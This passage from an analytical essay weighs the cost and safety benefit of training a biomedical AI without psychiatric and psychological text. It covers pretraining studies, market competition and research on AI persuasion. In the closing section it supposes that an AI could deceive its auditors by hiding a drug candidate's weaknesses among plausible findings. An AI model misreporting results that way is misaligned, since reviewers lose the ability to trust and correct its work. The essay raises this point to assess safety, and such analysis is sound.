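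The 1.1-point difference (before rounding) is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly two-thirds of it came from one dataset with 140 test questions. PubMedBERT had only about 100 million parameters, and it could label a passage or answer a yes-or-no question but couldn't write a trial protocol. The experiment shows that a small model can do without novels and encyclopedias, but it didn't test the effect of excluding psychiatry, because PubMed includes psychiatric research.

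Results for models that write text are less encouraging. *BioMamba* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained general models further on PubMed abstracts, either alone or mixed with general text, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In a model with 130 million parameters, training on PubMed alone lowered perplexity on PubMed text from 9.39 to 8.47 but raised it by about 5 percent on Wikipedia and other web pages. A mixture with 20 percent general text lowered PubMed perplexity slightly more, to 8.41, and avoided that increase. At 370 million parameters, training on PubMed alone gave worse results than the mixture even on PubMed text, with a perplexity of 9.91 compared with 9.32.

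These models had already learned from general text and partly forgot it, whereas a restricted AI would have nothing to forget. Yue and colleagues also report results for BioGPT-Large, an older model trained only on PubMed text from the start. Its perplexity on PubMed text was 10.0, compared with 6.7 for a medical model of similar size built on a general one. The comparison is rough, because the models divide text into tokens differently and the newer one benefited from several years of progress.

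Other research also supports starting from a general model. *Scaling Up Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models adapted from general ones beat models trained from scratch on every task it compared. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar comparison in French. One team trained a model from scratch on 7 gigabytes of medical text. Another adapted a general French model using less medical text and got competitive results at a fraction of the cost.

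Extra biomedical training does not seem to replace general reading skill. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on judging how well papers had reported clinical trials. Three biomedical models did worse than their general counterparts, even though they had been trained on similar papers. This is probably because most of the task was finding information in the paper.

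There is also a shortage of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a developer makes the best use of computation with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. By that rule, the 50.7 billion tokens of papers behind BioClinical ModernBERT would suit a model with

50.7 billion / 20 ≈ 2.5 billion parameters.

A developer could reuse the text several times and add more papers, but leading general models are trained on trillions of tokens. To approach that amount, the developer of a restricted AI would need computer code, mathematics and a great deal of web text, and would have to filter material about people out of all of it.

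The largest difference in cost comes from rivals' ability to reuse their general models. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, the latest version of its life-sciences model, on October 30, 2026. It has the same parameters as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI added no training data and did no further tuning. The two products differ in which questions they answer and who may use them.

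If life sciences brought in 5 percent of a general model's revenue, to use an invented figure, they would need to cover only 5 percent of its training cost. A developer who trained a restricted model at the same scale and earned the same life-science revenue would have to cover the whole cost, or 20 times as much. Filtering the data would cost very little by comparison. A company that already trains general models might be able to afford a second, smaller run, but a specialist company would struggle to keep up. A removable psychiatry module would avoid the second run, but the full version would still exist.

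### What it would compete with

OpenAI presents GPT-Rosalind as a model for all life-science research, and its customers include Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific. Infobae reports OpenAI's own scores for the two latest versions.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 28.9% | 49.6% |
| Analysis of genomic data | 16.7% | 37.7% |
| Tasks from working scientists | 44.0% | 61.3% |

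OpenAI ran these tests with the largest reasoning budget it tried, so customers may see lower performance in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) groups the three tests under beneficial capabilities. None of them is specific to psychiatry or brain disease, so they give little idea of how much the model would outperform a restricted AI in those fields. The research on rating interviews is more relevant, because general models often disagreed about which patients were depressed. This suggests that the loss is currently smaller than a list of excluded subjects implies, because general models also do some of that work badly, though the gap would grow if they improved.

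Anthropic's first report on the use of its Claude models in drug development covers projects with six organizations at several stages of the process, according to Inc. Russia. In one month, Claude designed about 35,000 antibody variants for Divergence Labs, which is developing a treatment for food allergies. In early laboratory tests, 20 variants detached the antibody IgE from immune cells, and three did so better than a standard drug. Bristol Myers Squibb used Claude to assess the trial plan for an early drug and estimate its chance of success. Enveda used it to check manufacturing documents, and it found all 11 problems that staff had found and seven they had missed.

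Most of these projects had not yet reached patients, and the antibody work needed no psychiatry. Assessing a trial plan might need it, depending on the drug. A customer who uses one system for both tasks does not have to decide in advance which of them involves the mind.

A restricted model would also compete with specialized biological models, which contain no psychology and which scientists do not reject for lacking it. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* treats biological design tools and general language models as parallel lines of development. It reports that researchers used Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn from genomes, to design 16 working viruses that infect and kill *E. coli*. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structure, is widely used, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

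But scientists use specialized models like AlphaFold for particular steps, not to read the literature or plan a project. Increasingly, a general model can operate the specialized ones. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* describes a workbench that lets GPT-Rosalind coordinate specialized tools. A restricted AI that did the same job would compete with GPT-Rosalind rather than AlphaFold.

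General models are also starting to do specialized work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's latest models did about as well as specialized protein models, or better, on most of its computer tests. They were still clearly weaker at predicting the structure of a whole protein. In the laboratory, proteins based on their designs showed signs of binding to five targets, although specialized models had helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. These are the developer's own results, but they suggest that a model without psychology could face competition from general models in protein design.

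### How much value would remain?

Let *e* be the share of a biomedical AI's value that lies in the excluded fields, and *q* the quality of its work elsewhere compared with an unrestricted AI. If the restricted AI is worth nothing in the excluded fields, then

value remaining = (1 − *e*) × *q*.

If *e* is 15 percent and *q* is 98 percent, about 83 percent (0.85 × 0.98) remains. Both inputs are invented, and the table shows the result for other values.

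| Share of value in excluded fields | Quality elsewhere 98% | Quality elsewhere 90% | Quality elsewhere 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | 87% | 78% |
| 15% | 83% | 77% | 68% |
| 27% | 72% | 66% | 58% |

The lowest share matches psychiatry's share of recent drug approvals, and the highest matches the share of registered trials that used a patient-reported outcome. Neither measures economic value, but they give some idea of how wide the range could be.

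Quality in the other fields matters as much as the size of the excluded ones. In the middle row, lowering *q* from 98 to 80 percent loses 15 percentage points, about as much as losing the excluded fields. The filtering experiments suggest that removing psychiatry alone would keep *q* high, but removing most general text, or training a much smaller model to save money, might lower it.

Even an AI that keeps 83 percent of its value can lose every sale. Suppose that an unrestricted system is worth 100 units to a drug company and a restricted one 83. If the company wants only one system, it will choose the restricted one only if

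price of unrestricted − price of restricted > 17.

The restricted system's developer would struggle to offer such a discount, because it has to recover the whole cost of training from a smaller market. The company would also gain nothing from buying both systems, except perhaps safety, because the unrestricted one already does everything the restricted one does, at least as well.

The 15 percent can also affect far more than 15 percent of projects. Suppose that a drug project involves ten tasks, and each has a 15 percent chance of needing excluded knowledge. If the chances are independent, the project avoids the problem entirely with probability

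0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20.

Four in five projects would then need another system or a human expert at least once. In reality, such tasks would cluster in projects on brain disease, so more projects would have none. But a company can't always tell in advance that its obesity drug will raise a psychiatric question, as rimonabant's developers discovered.

### Is the loss decisive?

The argument that the loss is decisive depends more on the market than on psychiatry. Buyers want one system, and rivals can offer it cheaply and are improving fast. GPT-Rosalind's scores rose by 17 to 21 percentage points between two versions. If the cost of separate training left a restricted AI even one version behind, the AI could lose more capability in chemistry and genomics than it lost by excluding psychiatry. Its developer would then have less revenue for the next version.

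However, many companies never develop psychiatric drugs, and large ones do not depend on a single AI system. Huxiu's *AI公司竞相布局生命科学，但药物研发的赢家可能仍是大型制药企业* (2026), an analysis of AI companies' move into medicine, argues that large drug companies can buy several companies' models and combine them with their own data and laboratories. It predicts that these assets will matter more than the quality of any one model, because AI can speed up early discovery but cannot skip the years of clinical trials. Such a company could use a restricted AI that was excellent at chemistry and have psychiatrists handle the questions it could not.

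Customers already accept some restrictions. On a test of knowledge related to biological risks, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 percent of questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent. OpenAI also requires qualified people to review GPT-Rosalind-6's results before anyone uses them for experiments or other important decisions. However, organizations go through an approval process to use GPT-Rosalind-6, which suggests that they find the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra a disadvantage. Approved customers can switch to GPT-Rosalind-6 to get some of the answers that GPT-6 Astra refuses to give, but changing the access rules would not give a model knowledge it never learned.

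If a rule bound all developers, no rival could offer the missing 17 units. Suppose there are ten developers, and restricting a system costs its developer 2 units of profit but produces 5 units of safety, which all ten share equally. A developer who acts alone loses 2 units of profit and gains 0.5 units of safety. If all ten act, each loses at most 2 units of profit and gains 5 units of safety. The best argument for a rule is that developers might all prefer this outcome even though none would restrict its system alone. Yudkowsky assumes a rule of this kind when he raises a possible exception for biology AI within a worldwide ban.

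Binding rules would remove the competitive disadvantage but not the medical loss. People with schizophrenia would still go without any drug that an unrestricted AI would have found. The rules would have to cover models that anyone can download, because retraining could restore much of the excluded knowledge. If the rules applied in only some countries, drug companies could run the relevant projects elsewhere.

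Without such rules, the loss is therefore probably decisive for a developer who wants to sell a general research assistant. It is much less serious for a chemistry or protein design tool, because buyers in those fields already use models without psychology. But much of the value of a biomedical research system comes from its ability to follow a project from the target to the trial.

### Does psychiatric text make a model persuasive?

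Whether any of these losses is justified depends on how much safer the exclusion makes the model. Research on persuasion suggests that models do not learn to influence people mainly from psychiatry, so removing it would probably not make them much safer.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and a better prompt made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one percentage point. The most effective prompt was an instruction to use facts and evidence. Two prompts based on more psychological techniques, drawing out the other person's experiences before arguing and appealing to their moral values, did worse than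 a plain instruction to persuade.

Research on conspiracy theories supports the same conclusion. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. When they later told the model to argue without facts or evidence, the effect largely disappeared.

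Some studies do find a benefit from knowing the audience. In debates with 900 Americans, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 had a clear advantage over human opponents only when it knew details such as the other person's age, education and politics. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's messages were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. The narrow exclusion would remove personality research, but a model would still learn about different kinds of people from news and fiction. None of these results depended on the psychiatric diagnoses or rating scales that the middle exclusion removes.

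A restricted biomedical AI would also keep a large stock of facts about its subject, and facts seem to be the most persuasive material. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An AI that couldn't tell what a reviewer was feeling could still hide a drug candidate's weaknesses among dozens of plausible findings about receptors and toxicity.

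These experiments measured changes of opinion after short conversations, not whether a system learns to satisfy the people who audit it. They also used models that had learned about people from general text, so they cannot show how persuasive a model without that text would be. But if general text is the main source of a model's influence over people, the middle exclusion gives up much of psychiatric drug development for little added safety. Removing the general text as well might make the AI safer, but it would also raise the cost of training and lower the quality of the AI's other work more than any other step.
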